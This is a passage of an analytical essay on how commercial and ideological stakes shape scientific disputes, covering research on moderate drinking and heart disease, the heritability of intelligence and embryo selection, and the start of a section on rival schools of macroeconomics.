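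The apparent protection for moderate drinkers is no longer statistically significant, and light drinking starts to look harmful. But the moderate drinkers' relative risk of 0.64 is still a large reduction, and it isn't significant partly because there were few of them. It would also be strange if four drinks a week caused heart attacks and ten did not.

Most of the change for light drinkers comes from comparing them with occasional drinkers instead of non-drinkers. Occasional drinkers had 28% fewer heart attacks than non-drinkers, even though they drank too little for alcohol to protect them. Srivatsa and colleagues interpret this as evidence that non-drinkers are unusually unhealthy. It could equally mean that occasional drinkers are unusually healthy, which would make any other group seem unhealthy by comparison.

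A Danish cohort study, *Identifying drinking patterns in a middle-aged population*, also left abstainers out of the comparison but found a different result. Men with a low-to-moderate drinking pattern had a 13% lower risk of death than men who drank at a low level, though the confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

The data therefore fit more than one theory, and because few people analyse them, agreement between papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Tim Stockwell and Timothy Naimi, two Canadian-based researchers, co-wrote both the 107-cohort analysis and the American reanalysis. The second paper is not a fully independent check on the first, though the overlap doesn't make either one wrong.

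### Whether funding explains the favourable findings

If industry money produced the J-curve, industry-funded research should find more benefit than other research. The two main tests of this seem at first to disagree.

*Alcohol, cardiovascular disease and industry funding* (Golder and McCambridge, 2021) examined 60 systematic reviews and traced which authors had ever received research money from the alcohol industry. All 14 reviews by authors who had received such money concluded that small amounts of alcohol protect against cardiovascular disease. Of the other 46 reviews, 25 found a protective effect, 19 found none and two were inconclusive.

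The earlier test, McCambridge and Hartwell's *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (2014), sorted 84 of the underlying cohort studies by possible industry funding. It found no difference for coronary heart disease, deaths from cardiovascular disease or deaths from all causes. The results differed only for new strokes, where drinkers had a relative risk of 0.88 in studies with possible industry funding and 1.07 in the rest. Jim McCambridge, who studies the industry's influence on science and is critical of it, worked on both papers, so a difference in the researchers' sympathies can't explain why the two papers' results conflict.

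Funding may matter more in reviews than in the cohort studies they draw on, which could reconcile the results. Sick-quitter bias distorts a cohort study whoever pays for it, so independent and industry-funded cohorts could show the same false benefit. Reviewers also choose which diseases to study. Thirteen of the 14 industry-linked reviews looked at broad outcomes such as coronary heart disease, compared with 19 of the other 46. Independent reviewers more often studied high blood pressure, stroke or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), where there is less sign of a benefit. These choices may therefore explain some of the gap between the two groups.

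The 2014 paper also used a very crude measure of funding. It put a study in the industry group if any author had ever accepted travel money from the industry, or if an author's university had ever taken industry money for health research. That group therefore includes many nearly independent studies, which would hide a moderate effect of funding.

The 2021 result is weaker than "14 out of 14" suggests, because only five groups of co-authors wrote the reviews. If industry money made no difference and every review had the same 54% chance of finding protection as the independent ones, 14 separate reviews would all find it about once in 5,000 tries. But if each group would reach the same conclusion every time, there are only five separate results, and all five groups would find protection about once in 20 tries.

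The independent reviews have a similar problem. Jürgen Rehm, an alcohol researcher in Toronto with no known industry funding, co-wrote 12 of them. Four of the 12 found a protective effect, compared with 21 of the other 34.

Golder and McCambridge say their study does not prove bias, but they found that the industry-linked reviews had more influence. Other papers cited these reviews an average of 21 times a year, compared with nine times for the rest. Their share of the literature has fallen, from three of the five reviews published by 2000 to 14 of the 60 published by 2020.

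### The MACH trial

A large randomised trial could settle much of this, because the researchers would decide who drinks. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started one, the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, or MACH. Researchers were to assign 7,800 people aged 50 or over at high risk of heart disease to one drink a day or none, and follow them for an average of six years.

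The trial had a budget of $100 million. McCambridge and Mialon cite reports that about two-thirds of this came from five alcohol producers, and they know of no earlier industry funding of research on that scale. The companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) gave the money through a foundation that raises private funds for the NIH.

According to Golder and McCambridge, the researchers approached the companies with the idea, and the companies agreed to pay to advance their commercial interests. Officials at the NIH's alcohol institute had helped seek the money, in violation of the agency's rules. After press reports about this, advisers to the NIH's director reviewed the trial, and the agency ended it in June 2018, only months after it had begun to recruit.

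The advisers also objected to the design, which was much better suited to finding a benefit than a harm. The main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes, related heart and artery problems, and deaths. It left out heart failure and new cases of cancer, which the researchers would have recorded only as side effects.

The trial's size and length also mattered, as some invented but realistic numbers show. Each group would have had 3,900 people. Suppose 15% of the abstainers had one of the main outcomes, and a daily drink reduced that risk by 15%. There would be about 585 cases among the abstainers and 497 among the drinkers. That difference of 88 is much larger than the 30 or so that chance would typically produce.

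If half of each group were women, 2% of the abstaining women developed breast cancer within six years, and a daily drink raised the risk by 10%, there would be 39 cases among the abstainers and 43 among the drinkers. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine. Many cancers also take longer than six years to appear. An honestly run trial on this plan could easily have reported a real benefit to the heart and missed a real increase in cancer. Trial registration, which makes researchers name their outcomes in advance, would not have prevented this.

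The trial's leader, Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard, had co-written the 2011 meta-analysis that found drinkers had less heart disease. The only industry money that Golder and McCambridge list for him is the companies' later funding of MACH, which can't have produced his earlier conclusion. As with the Harvard review of sugar, industry seems to have chosen a researcher who already held a favorable view rather than influenced his view, but here the researchers asked for the money.

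The industry's commercial stake probably prolonged the dispute in this case. Its money made a very expensive trial affordable, but its involvement shaped the trial or at least discredited it. A comparable trial funded by the European Research Council, the University of Navarra's UNATI trial in Spain, began recruiting in 2024. A better-designed trial in 2018 would have started six years earlier. UNATI randomly assigns about 10,000 drinkers aged 50 to 75 to advice either to abstain or to drink moderately, and it has not yet reported its main results.

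### Two government reviews

The US government revises its dietary guidelines every five years, and for the 2025–2030 edition it ended up with two reviews of alcohol. In April 2022 a federal committee on underage drinking approved the Alcohol Intake and Health Study. That December, Congress gave $1.3 million for a review by the National Academies.

The National Academies reported in December 2024 that moderate drinking was associated with fewer deaths from all causes but a higher risk of some diseases. The other team's draft, *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study* (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025), came out a month later and was much less favourable to alcohol. In the final version, the risk of dying prematurely because of alcohol was 1 in 1,000 at one drink a day and 1 in 25 at two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

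The two reviews measured different things. The National Academies counted deaths from all causes, so its comparison can reflect advantages moderate drinkers have that are unrelated to alcohol, such as higher incomes. The other team counted only deaths attributed to alcohol. Priscilla Martinez-Matyszczyk, a member of that team, told the Associated Press that they did this to avoid such confounding factors (Ungar and Swenson, 2026, *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol*).

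The attribution method starts with a list of conditions that alcohol can cause or prevent. For each one, researchers estimate how much a given amount of drinking raises or lowers the risk. They then weight each estimate by the condition's share of deaths and add up the results. The total includes protective effects as well as harmful ones, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Alcohol Use In The United States*.

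The total depends heavily on the figure for heart disease. Suppose heart disease and stroke cause 25% of deaths and a daily drink reduces those deaths by 4%, while cancers, injuries and other harms of alcohol cause 10% of deaths and a daily drink raises those by 15%. Total deaths would then rise by 1.5% − 1%, or 0.5%. If the drink reduced deaths from heart disease and stroke by 8% instead, total deaths would fall by 0.5%. So the method removes some of the confounding, but its result still depends on how much, if at all, moderate drinking protects the heart, which has long been disputed.

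A near-balance of this kind may also explain why the risk rises so steeply from one drink to two. Kevin Shield, who led the draft report, told The ASCO Post (*New research links low alcohol consumption to elevated health risks*) that low levels of drinking may be linked to less heart disease and stroke. But his team found no significant protection once they counted the other conditions.

### The missing study and the argument over bias

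The team submitted its final report in March 2025. In January 2026 the new guidelines advised Americans to consume "less alcohol for better overall health". They kept a numerical limit on saturated fat but dropped the one for alcohol, which had been two drinks a day for men and one for women. The study appeared in the *Journal of Studies on Alcohol and Drugs* in June 2026.

Robert Vincent, the former official who oversaw the study, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the government had sidelined it. In Scientific American's *Former U.S. health official explains why the Trump administration ‘ignored’ a key alcohol study*, he says people in the industry and inside the health department told him to "kill this thing". He lost his job in the federal layoffs of April 2025 and believes the study was the reason, so he has a personal stake in this account.

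The department called claims of sidelining "inaccurate" and said that officials had reviewed the study alongside the other evidence, but Rumney (2026) reported for Reuters that the administration did not consider the findings. The department's statement is also hard to reconcile with a November 2025 law that required it to consider only the National Academies' review when it wrote the advice on alcohol. If officials followed that law, they had a legal reason to set the other study aside, whatever they thought of it.

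The House Oversight Committee argues that the study was also biased from the start. It calls all six researchers "anti-alcohol advocates" and says they had settled on their conclusion in advance. Shield and Naimi had both worked on Canada's 2023 guidance, which, in the committee's summary, holds that no amount of alcohol is safe. According to minutes from March 2023, the new review would follow "the Canadian approach". The committee also says that a board member of the US Alcohol Policy Alliance, a campaign group, was largely responsible for choosing the team.

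That last point is the most serious, because it concerns an ideological stake in how the team was picked, and the rest is weaker. Most of the evidence against the individual members is that their earlier research had found alcohol harmful, which would be true of many competent researchers in the field. In the minutes, "the Canadian approach" refers to a method, a review of deaths attributed to alcohol, although the organisers could have guessed roughly what it would find. A third of the reviews by Rehm, one of the six, had found that alcohol protects the heart. The committee also calls the study a duplicate of the National Academies' review, but the dates in the committee's own footnotes show that the study came first.

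Vincent says the government vetted the researchers thoroughly for conflicts of interest. The researchers reply mainly by defending their method and their advice. They recommend that adults who already drink have no more than one drink a day, which does not fit the committee's accusation that they want to eliminate alcohol. Naimi welcomed the message that less is better but said people need a number to make an informed choice. Martinez-Matyszczyk told Vox that some people who might otherwise have cut down would get sick.

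The National Academies had faced the opposite complaint, and in December 2023 they dropped scientists who had worked on MACH from their panel after criticism of the scientists' industry ties. Both bodies would have been harder to attack if they had followed Bero and Grundy's advice and put people with opposing views on the same panel.

In his editorial, Vincent wrote that the problems of alcohol policy are "not rooted in scientific uncertainty". He is right about heavy drinking but overstates the case about one drink a day, since his own study put the risk at 1 in 1,000 and that result depends on a disputed estimate of alcohol's effect on the heart. The distillers' trade association overstated the case against the study when it cited the House committee's findings as proof that the study was "irretrievably flawed", because complaints about who did the work don't show an error in the calculations.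 The industry campaigned against the draft guidelines, and the final version sets no specific limit on drinking. The public record does not show whether the campaign caused the omission, and a drinks company is unlikely to have chosen "less alcohol" as the advice.

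## How heritable intelligence is, and why the argument has lasted

Psychologists and geneticists have argued for more than a century about how much of the difference between people's IQ scores comes from their genes. The stakes have been mostly ideological, because until a few years ago hardly anyone could make money from the answer. Heritability measures something narrower than most people assume, and it doesn't by itself justify political conclusions. But people are tempted to think that if the differences are largely genetic, inequality is natural and better schools can do little about it, and that a large role for environment favours social reform.

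### What heritability means

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within one population, that is due to genetic differences between its members. Variance measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose genes account for 100 units of the variance in a country's test scores and environments for another 100. Heritability is then 100/200, or 0.50. If the country makes its homes and schools more alike, so that environments contribute only 50 units, heritability rises to 100/150, or 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed.

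A heritability of 0.50 means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in intelligence within a population, not that half of any one person's intelligence comes from their genes. A heritable trait can still change. Height is more heritable than intelligence on most estimates, yet average height rose by several centimetres in many countries during the twentieth century, and average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade. Heritability within one population also can't explain a difference between two populations.

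### The twin method

Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twin researchers divide the variance into heritability (h²), shared environment (c², whatever makes children from the same home alike) and a remainder that includes errors of measurement. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, the correlations between their scores should be:

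identical twins = h² + c²

fraternal twins = ½h² + c²

Subtracting one line from the other removes c², so heritability is twice the gap between the two correlations. With correlations of 0.85 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × 0.25, or 0.50. Shared environment is 0.85 − 0.50, or 0.35, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.15.

The formula doubles the gap between the two correlations, so it also doubles any error in that gap. Fehr (1969), in *Critique of Hereditarian Accounts*, objected that identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. If this adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the corrected correlation is 0.80, and heritability falls to 2 × 0.20, or 0.40.

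The psychologist Jay Joseph, in Mad in America's *Twin Studies are Still in Trouble*, argues that the assumption of equal environments is false and that genetic interpretations of twin studies are therefore invalid. Aporia's *A response to Sasha Gusev on IQ* defends the assumption with a 2013 study by Dalton Conley and colleagues, in which identical twins who knew they were identical had school grades about as similar as those of identical twins who wrongly believed they were fraternal. That is good evidence against bias from the label, but identical twins may also spend more time together than fraternal twins or choose the same friends more often. Joseph's conclusion is still too strong, because a false assumption shifts the heritability estimate but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero. In the example above, similar treatment would have to explain the entire gap of 0.25 to do that.

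Assortative mating pushes the estimate the other way. People tend to have children with partners of similar intelligence, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the formula assumes. This raises their correlation and shrinks the gap, so the formula underestimates the influence of genes and overestimates that of shared environment. If fraternal twins shared 55% of the relevant genetic variation instead of 50%, the gap of 0.25 would imply a heritability of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Some researchers allow for this by adding data on the twins' parents. PsyPost's *Genetics, not shared environments, drives parent-child similarities in cognitive ability* describes one such study, which attributed the resemblance between parents and children mainly to genes.

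Heritability estimates also depend on age. In the twin studies that Bouchard (2013) reviews, heritability rises until about age 20, while the share of variation due to shared environment falls from about 0.55 in childhood. The DNA variants involved may change as well. A July 2026 study linked rare variants to cognition most strongly in early childhood and common ones more strongly later on, according to the University of Bristol's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood*. Two very different figures for the heritability of IQ can therefore both be right if they refer to different ages.

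### Jensen, Lewontin and the Burt affair

The modern dispute began in 1969, when Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley, published a long article on how much schooling could raise IQ. He put the heritability of IQ at about 0.80, using twin and family data. He also argued that extra teaching for poor children had failed, although the programmes were only a few years old. He suggested that genes probably helped to explain why black Americans scored lower on average than white Americans, but had no direct genetic evidence for this. The suggestion about race got most of the attention because the country was then fighting over school integration and spending on the poor. Students demonstrated against Jensen, and he received threats.

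The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1970 with an example about seeds. A farmer takes a handful of genetically varied seed and sows half in good soil and half in poor soil. Within each plot every plant gets the same conditions, so all the differences in height are genetic and heritability is 1. But the difference between the plots' average heights comes entirely from the soil. Jensen answered that high heritability within groups at least makes a genetic difference between them more likely. That argument works only if the groups live in similar conditions, and legal segregation had ended just a few years earlier. Lewontin's logic was stronger, but he had a political stake too, and he ended his reply by saying that he opposed the kind of society he thought Jensen wanted.

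Jensen based his figure of 0.80 partly on *The Genetic Determination of Differences in Intelligence* (Burt, 1966). Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, reported that identical twins separated in infancy had very similar intelligence despite growing up in very different homes. These data were unusually valuable because, if separated twins' homes are unrelated, the correlation between the twins' scores measures heritability directly, without a comparison to fraternal twins.

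In *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974), the psychologist Leon Kamin pointed out that Burt had reported the same correlation, 0.771, in three papers while his sample grew from 21 pairs to 53. Adding pairs would almost certainly have changed the third decimal place. Jensen also checked Burt's figures and found them unusable. In 1979 Burt's official biographer concluded that Burt had invented some of his data. Later writers have defended Burt as careless rather than dishonest, but researchers no longer rely on his numbers.

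Anyone with the three papers could have spotted the problem, but researchers who liked the conclusion had been citing them for years before Kamin, who disliked it, looked closely. Motivated reasoning presumably helped keep the bad data in use and later helped get rid of them. But Kamin also claimed that no good evidence showed IQ to be heritable at all. This went well beyond what he had found, since smaller studies of separated twins had produced correlations much like Burt's. He also spent part of the book on early IQ testers who supported sterilisation and limits on immigration, which is real history but has no bearing on the size of a correlation.

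American geneticists tried to calm the argument in the 1970s with a formal resolution on race and intelligence. Serpico, a philosopher at the University of Genoa, uses the resolution's troubled history to examine what makes scientists' communication with the public succeed or fail.

### *The Bell Curve* and the psychologists' task force

In 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*. They argued that IQ strongly affects who becomes poor in America and put its heritability between 0.4 and 0.8. They also wanted to end welfare payments that they thought encouraged poor women to have children. They wrote that genes and environment were both probably involved in the black-white gap in IQ scores, without saying how much each contributed.

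In 1996, an American Psychological Association task force led by Ulric Neisser accepted more of the book's factual claims than many critics had. It reported that IQ tests predict school results fairly well, and that the heritability of IQ is about 0.45 in childhood and 0.75 by the end of adolescence. It found no support for a genetic explanation of the black-white gap, and no adequate explanation of any other kind.

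The task force made no proposals about welfare, and its numbers couldn't have settled whether a government should pay benefits to poor mothers. That depends on what the payments do and what people think they owe one another. Someone could support or oppose the payments whether they believed heritability was 0.30 or 0.75.

### The politics of the researchers

Pastore's *The Nature-Nurture Controversy* (1949) was the first systematic attempt to compare scientists' politics with their science. He studied 24 British and American scientists who had written about heredity and environment between 1900 and 1940. He classed 11 of the 12 who stressed heredity as conservatives, and 11 of the 12 who stressed environment as liberals or radicals. The exceptions were Lewis Terman, a liberal who stressed heredity, and the behaviourist John B. Watson, a conservative who stressed environment. If politics and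 science were unrelated, a match this close would occur about once in 19,000 tries.

Pastore assigned both labels himself, so knowing a man's politics could have affected how he read his science. Hermann Muller, whom he labelled an environmentalist, had proposed improving humanity by breeding from outstanding men. Pastore also saw that scientists whose politics clashed with their science might have kept quiet about politics and so been left out of his count. He thought that political loyalties had significantly shaped his subjects' scientific positions, but he had little evidence about whether the politics or the science came first. He accepted that some of them had probably based their politics on their science.

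For *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing*, Snyderman and Rothman surveyed about 1,000 psychologists and education specialists in 1984, and roughly 65% replied. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that IQ is significantly heritable within groups. Asked about the black-white gap in IQ, 45% attributed it to both genes and environment, 15% to environment alone and 1% to genes alone. Most of the others said the data were insufficient or didn't answer.

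*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence* (Rindermann, Becker and Coyle, 2016) reports a follow-up to this work, in which far fewer people took part. Of the 1,345 people invited, 265 (20%) responded, and no more than 102 (under 8%) answered any of the published questions. The invitations went to people who had recently published on intelligence in certain journals. Thompson (2013) lists eight of these journals, mostly in psychology and education and none in genetics.

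*Expert survey*, a set of slides that Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013) presented to other intelligence researchers, reports that respondents attributed an average of 47% of the black-white gap to genes. Only 8% of those invited answered, so the average is weak evidence of what experts in general think. If the other 92% would have said 20%, the average for the whole group would be about 22%. In any case, opinions are not evidence about what causes the gap. Thompson (2016) reports that only 73% said yes even to the easier question of whether the evidence allows a reasonable estimate of heritability in developed countries.

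In a 2020 article in the journal *Intelligence*, the team reported the respondents' own politics. About 54% placed themselves on the left and 24% on the right, and those further right tended to attribute a larger share of the gap to genes (a correlation of 0.48). The pattern Pastore found was still there, though politics accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in opinion. As in 1949, the direction of cause is unclear. A better test than asking researchers for their opinions is to give researchers of known politics the same data to analyse, as a later experiment on immigration and welfare did.

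### What each camp says about the other

Harwood (1977) observed that people on both sides were quick to call their opponents' arguments ideology while regarding their own as carefully derived from the evidence.

Hereditarians say that egalitarian politics suppresses true findings. Thompson lists loss of funding, harassment and sometimes loss of a job among the reasons intelligence researchers keep their opinions to themselves. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard, who led the best-known study of separated twins, writes that the journal *Human Development* published Joseph's attack on his work without inviting a reply, then rejected his rebuttal, and offered him 3,000 words only after he appealed (Bouchard, 2023). He published his answer elsewhere. Suppression is hard to measure because suppressed papers don't appear in the literature, but if it were strong and one-sided, the published estimates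 of heritability should be too low, and twin researchers have published high estimates for decades.

Opponents of hereditarian research say that it attracts people who want to justify a racial or social hierarchy, and it plainly has attracted some. Winston (1998) describes a network of scientists active after the Second World War and quotes one of them, Henry Garrett, a former president of the American Psychological Association. In 1963 Garrett said that racial mixing could be "catastrophic" for the United States.

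Joseph (2018) calculates in *Twenty-Two Invalidating Aspects of the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart (MISTRA)* that the Pioneer Fund paid for about 60% of Bouchard's study, or $1.42 million. The fund, set up in the 1930s to support eugenics and research on racial differences, had an obvious ideological stake, but the study's main result closely matched those of earlier, smaller studies. The fund seems more likely to have chosen a study whose results it expected to favor than to have influenced the results.

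In *Beyond Versus* (2014), the philosopher James Tabery offers a less accusing explanation: the two sides ask different causal questions. Jensen's side asks how much of the variation in a population is due to genes, while Lewontin's asks how genes and environments act together as a person develops. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, shows how both can be right. Children with it suffer brain damage if they eat normal amounts of an amino acid found in most protein. If all children eat an ordinary diet, genes account for which of them suffer this damage, yet a diet low in that amino acid prevents it.

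Tabery's account fits the exchange between Jensen and Lewontin very well. It explains less of the later dispute, because geneticists on both sides now ask the same question, how much of the variation in intelligence is genetic, and still get different estimates.

### The missing heritability

Since the 2000s geneticists have been able to search DNA directly for variants linked to a trait. A genome-wide association study tests whether people who carry a variant tend to score higher or lower on the trait. According to the geneticist Sasha Gusev's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, in The Infinitesimal, adding up the effects of common variants gives a heritability of about 20–30% for the average trait, while twin studies give 50–60%. Geneticists call the gap missing heritability. Either the genome-wide studies had failed to detect many of the relevant variants, or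 the twin figures were too high.

DNA-based figures can also be too high. Parents who carry variants linked to education may bring up their children differently, and families with particular ancestry may live near better schools. In both cases a variant will appear to affect the child even if it does nothing in the child's brain. Comparing siblings avoids this, because each child inherits a random selection of a parent's variants. *Towards a deeper understanding of nature and nurture* describes a study of fraternal twins in which DNA predicted differences in IQ and school results less well within families than across the population.

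*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) found that genetic associations with cognitive ability, education and five other traits shrank in comparisons between siblings. Gusev used this result to argue that intelligence is less genetic than height. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's page *Sasha Gusev*, a later preprint by Tan and colleagues attributed the difference to an error in how Howe's team had filled in missing DNA data and, after correcting it, found that intelligence and height looked alike.

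But the same preprint found that something other than people's own genes contributed to the associations for 27 of 34 traits. The behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, quoted on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, contrasted its median heritability for behavioural traits, 0.048, with the 0.8 that Jensen usually gave for intelligence. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the preprint's figure covers many kinds of behaviour and only the common variants that the studies measured, while Jensen's covered intelligence alone and included every kind of genetic difference.

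Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues made the biggest attempt to find the missing variants in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026, first published online in November 2025). They used almost complete genomes from 347,630 unrelated British people of European ancestry, so they could include rare variants. They also estimated heritability from the resemblance between 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Averaged over 34 traits, the DNA accounted for 88% of the heritability they found in relatives. For a short test of reasoning called fluid intelligence, the estimate was 0.41 from relatives and 0.33 from DNA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

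Both camps claimed victory, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing*. Hereditarians said the missing genes had been found. Their opponents said total heritability was low, at 41% even among relatives, below the 50–80% hereditarians expect for IQ.

Hereditarians have a good explanation for part of the shortfall. The test took only a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different scores. Its reliability is about 0.61, so roughly 39% of the variance in scores is measurement noise. Dividing the scores' heritability of 0.33 by 0.61 gives a heritability of about 0.54 for the underlying ability.

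But this correction can't remove bias in the 0.33 itself. Gusev points out that the estimates for fluid intelligence and education were 48–61% before any adjustment, and fell to 32–34% as Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and for smaller and smaller areas of birth. The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height. He admits that nobody knows whether the final adjustment corrects too little or too much.

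Gusev argues more broadly that three different methods now give a heritability of about 30% for the average trait, so twin studies must overestimate it by a factor of about two. This is a serious challenge to the twin method, but an average over many traits is weak evidence about intelligence in particular. The large sibling study he relies on didn't cover cognitive traits, apparently because of restrictions on the data. The one sibling study of IQ that Astral Codex Ten mentions gave 75%, with a wide margin of error. For years of education, the largest sibling study that Gusev cites gave 7.6%, with a range from below zero to about 26%. More data from siblings could settle much of the dispute, and if the restrictions exist because the subject is sensitive, they are delaying a study that both sides should want.

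Astral Codex Ten concludes that neither side has won. It notes that the gap between twin estimates and other estimates of heritability is about as large for traits such as white blood cell count as it is for IQ. Hardly anyone has a political stake in white blood cells, so much of the disagreement over IQ probably comes from something about the methods that nobody yet understands, rather than from bias. The essay lists assortative mating among the reasons Gusev's side gives for high twin estimates, but in the standard twin formula assortative mating lowers the estimate.

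The new data have narrowed the argument. Kamin's claim that IQ might not be heritable at all is now very hard to defend, and DNA studies have not confirmed Jensen's estimate of 0.80. Geneticists could plausibly settle on a figure anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7 for adults in rich countries, and researchers' expectations within that range still differ by camp.

### Twins reared apart, again

While geneticists collected genomes, other researchers went back to the data on separated twins. Bouchard's group had reported in *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) that about 70% of the variance in IQ was associated with genetic variation. The group had also tested fraternal twins raised apart, who should resemble each other about half as much as identical twins do if genes are the explanation. It left their IQ correlation out of the paper, citing lack of space and the smaller sample (30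 pairs, against 56 identical pairs).

Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart" IQ Study*, compared the IQ correlations of identical and fraternal twins, using figures the Minnesota group published after the study ended in 2000. The correlations did not differ significantly, and he suggests that the study therefore failed the first step in showing that IQ is heritable. He is right that the 1990 article should have included the comparison. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. If the true correlations were 0.70 and 0.35, a comparison with the 1990 sample sizes would have reached significance only a little more than half the time. The later samples were larger, so his result is somewhat more informative.

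Bouchard replied that breeding experiments with animals make it almost certain that genes affect human behaviour too. That is a good reason to doubt that heritability is zero, but not to prefer an estimate of 0.70 to one of 0.40.

Horvath and Fabricant, in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* (2025), collected 87 published pairs and sorted them by how much their schooling differed. The average IQ gap was 5.8 points for pairs with similar schooling, 12.1 for those with somewhat different schooling and 15.1 for those with very different schooling. The gap is typically 6 points for identical twins raised together and 16.9 for strangers, according to Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ*.

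Even in the group with very different schooling, the twins' scores had a correlation of 0.56, whereas strangers' would be zero. That group also had only 10 pairs, as ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals* notes, so the study gives little support to readers who concluded that schooling can make identical twins as different as strangers. The middle group's scores must have been unusually spread out, because their correlation of 0.80 would normally go with an average gap of about 7.6 points rather than 12.1. The brighter twin may also have stayed in school longer because of being brighter. Still, pairs with similar schooling push the correlation up, so a study with few pairs whose schooling was very different will tend to overstate heritability. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* reports that Horvath and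 Fabricant want earlier researchers to share anonymised data on each pair. This would let both camps check the old results.

### A commercial stake in high heritability

Companies now sell genetic predictions of intelligence to couples choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation. One, Herasight, produced *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). It tests a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a trait.

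Embryos from one couple are siblings, so the product is worth buying only if the score works within families. Gusev and his critics disagree about whether it does. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, the score's correlation with test results fell slightly, from 0.41 across the population to 0.36 within families. After correcting for the test's unreliability, the company estimated the within-family correlation at 0.456.

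That figure largely determines what customers get for their money. IQ has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 15 points. Siblings' scores vary about 0.71 times as much as those of the whole population, and the best of five embryos will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the family's mean. The expected gain from choosing it over an embryo picked at random is therefore:

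15 × 0.456 × 0.71 × 1.16 = about 5.6 IQ points

If the effect within families were half as large, the gain would be 2.8 points. The company therefore has a strong commercial stake in one answer to a question that used to be mainly political.

The company's commercial stake has already limited what other researchers can check. All three of the journal's reviewers first asked for full details of how the company builds its score, and the company refused because the score is a commercial product. Two reviewers accepted this, the third recommended rejection, and the editors published the paper. The company did describe its tests in detail and repeat the analysis with a score made from public data. Researchers with access to the same databases can repeat those tests, but they can't verify the score that customers buy.

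Wainschtein and several of his co-authors work for Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines and gains if rare variants matter. Their results don't fit that interest very neatly, since common variants accounted for over three times as much heritability as rare ones in their study.

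## Rival schools of macroeconomics

Since the 1970s, two schools of macroeconomists, who study whole economies, have disagreed about what causes recessions and whether governments can do much about them. As with intelligence, the stakes are mainly ideological. Politicians who want a bigger state benefit from evidence that public spending can end a recession, and their opponents benefit from evidence that it can't. Many macroeconomists also have an identity stake, because they trained in a department known for one school's views.

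The economist Robert Hall named the schools in 1976, according to Conversable Economist's *Freshwater and Saltwater Economists* (2013). Freshwater economists tended to work near the Great Lakes, at universities such as Chicago and Minnesota, and saltwater economists near the coasts, at Harvard, MIT or Berkeley. Hall wrote that the freshwater school blamed recessions on changes in supply, meaning what the economy can produce, and thought governments could hardly affect output. The saltwater school blamed changes in demand and thought policy could offset them. He called this division a gross oversimplification, since many economists fell in between.

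Suppose people decide to save more and buy fewer cars. In a typical freshwater model, prices and wages adjust quickly, other goods become cheap enough to sell, and car workers soon find new jobs. In a typical saltwater model, contracts fix many wages in advance, so carmakers lay off workers, who then buy less too. Government spending can put them back to work. A freshwater economist would reply that people will cut back now because they expect higher taxes later to pay for the spending. The economist would add that many of the workers the government hires would have found other jobs anyway.

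Freshwater economists also assumed rational expectations, meaning that people forecast a policy's effects as well as the available information allows. Hall joked that some models gave everyone the foresight of an experienced MIT economist. But he thought nearly all macroeconomists had accepted some version of the idea by 1976, so the schools differed more over how fast wages and prices could respond.

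An ideological stake evidently doesn't always keep a dispute going. Macroeconomists had just settled another dispute that was at least as political. In the 1950s Keynesians typically thought that the money supply had little to do with recessions, while monetarists such as Milton Friedman, a champion of free markets, thought it mattered a great deal. By the mid-1970s many Keynesians had accepted Friedman's point.

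### The Lucas critique and real business cycles

In the 1960s economists forecast the effects of policy with large sets of equations, which they estimated from past data. Robert Lucas of Chicago objected in 1976 that a new policy changes people's expectations, and therefore the behaviour the equations describe. This became known as the Lucas critique.

One of Lucas's examples was a temporary tax cut. Suppose a household usually spends 90 cents of each extra dollar when its income rises permanently. An economist who relies on that pattern will predict that a $1,000 tax cut raises the household's spending by $900. But if the household knows that the cut will last only a year, it may spread the money over 20 years and spend just $50 in the first. Lucas wanted economists to build models from people's preferences and the available technology, which should stay the same when policy changes.

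Lawrence Summers, then at Harvard, doubted that this would improve forecasts much. He pointed out in *The Scientific Illusion in Empirical Macroeconomics* (1991) that people who can't borrow may spend a whole tax cut at once, and that others won't notice the cut is temporary. Studies of windfalls had found that people spent well over 15% of the money on nondurable goods alone, more than the patient household in the example would spend on everything.

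Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott carried out Lucas's programme in 1982 with real business cycle theory, which explains recessions by changes in productivity. Economists calculate those changes as a remainder:

change in productivity = change in output − change in inputs

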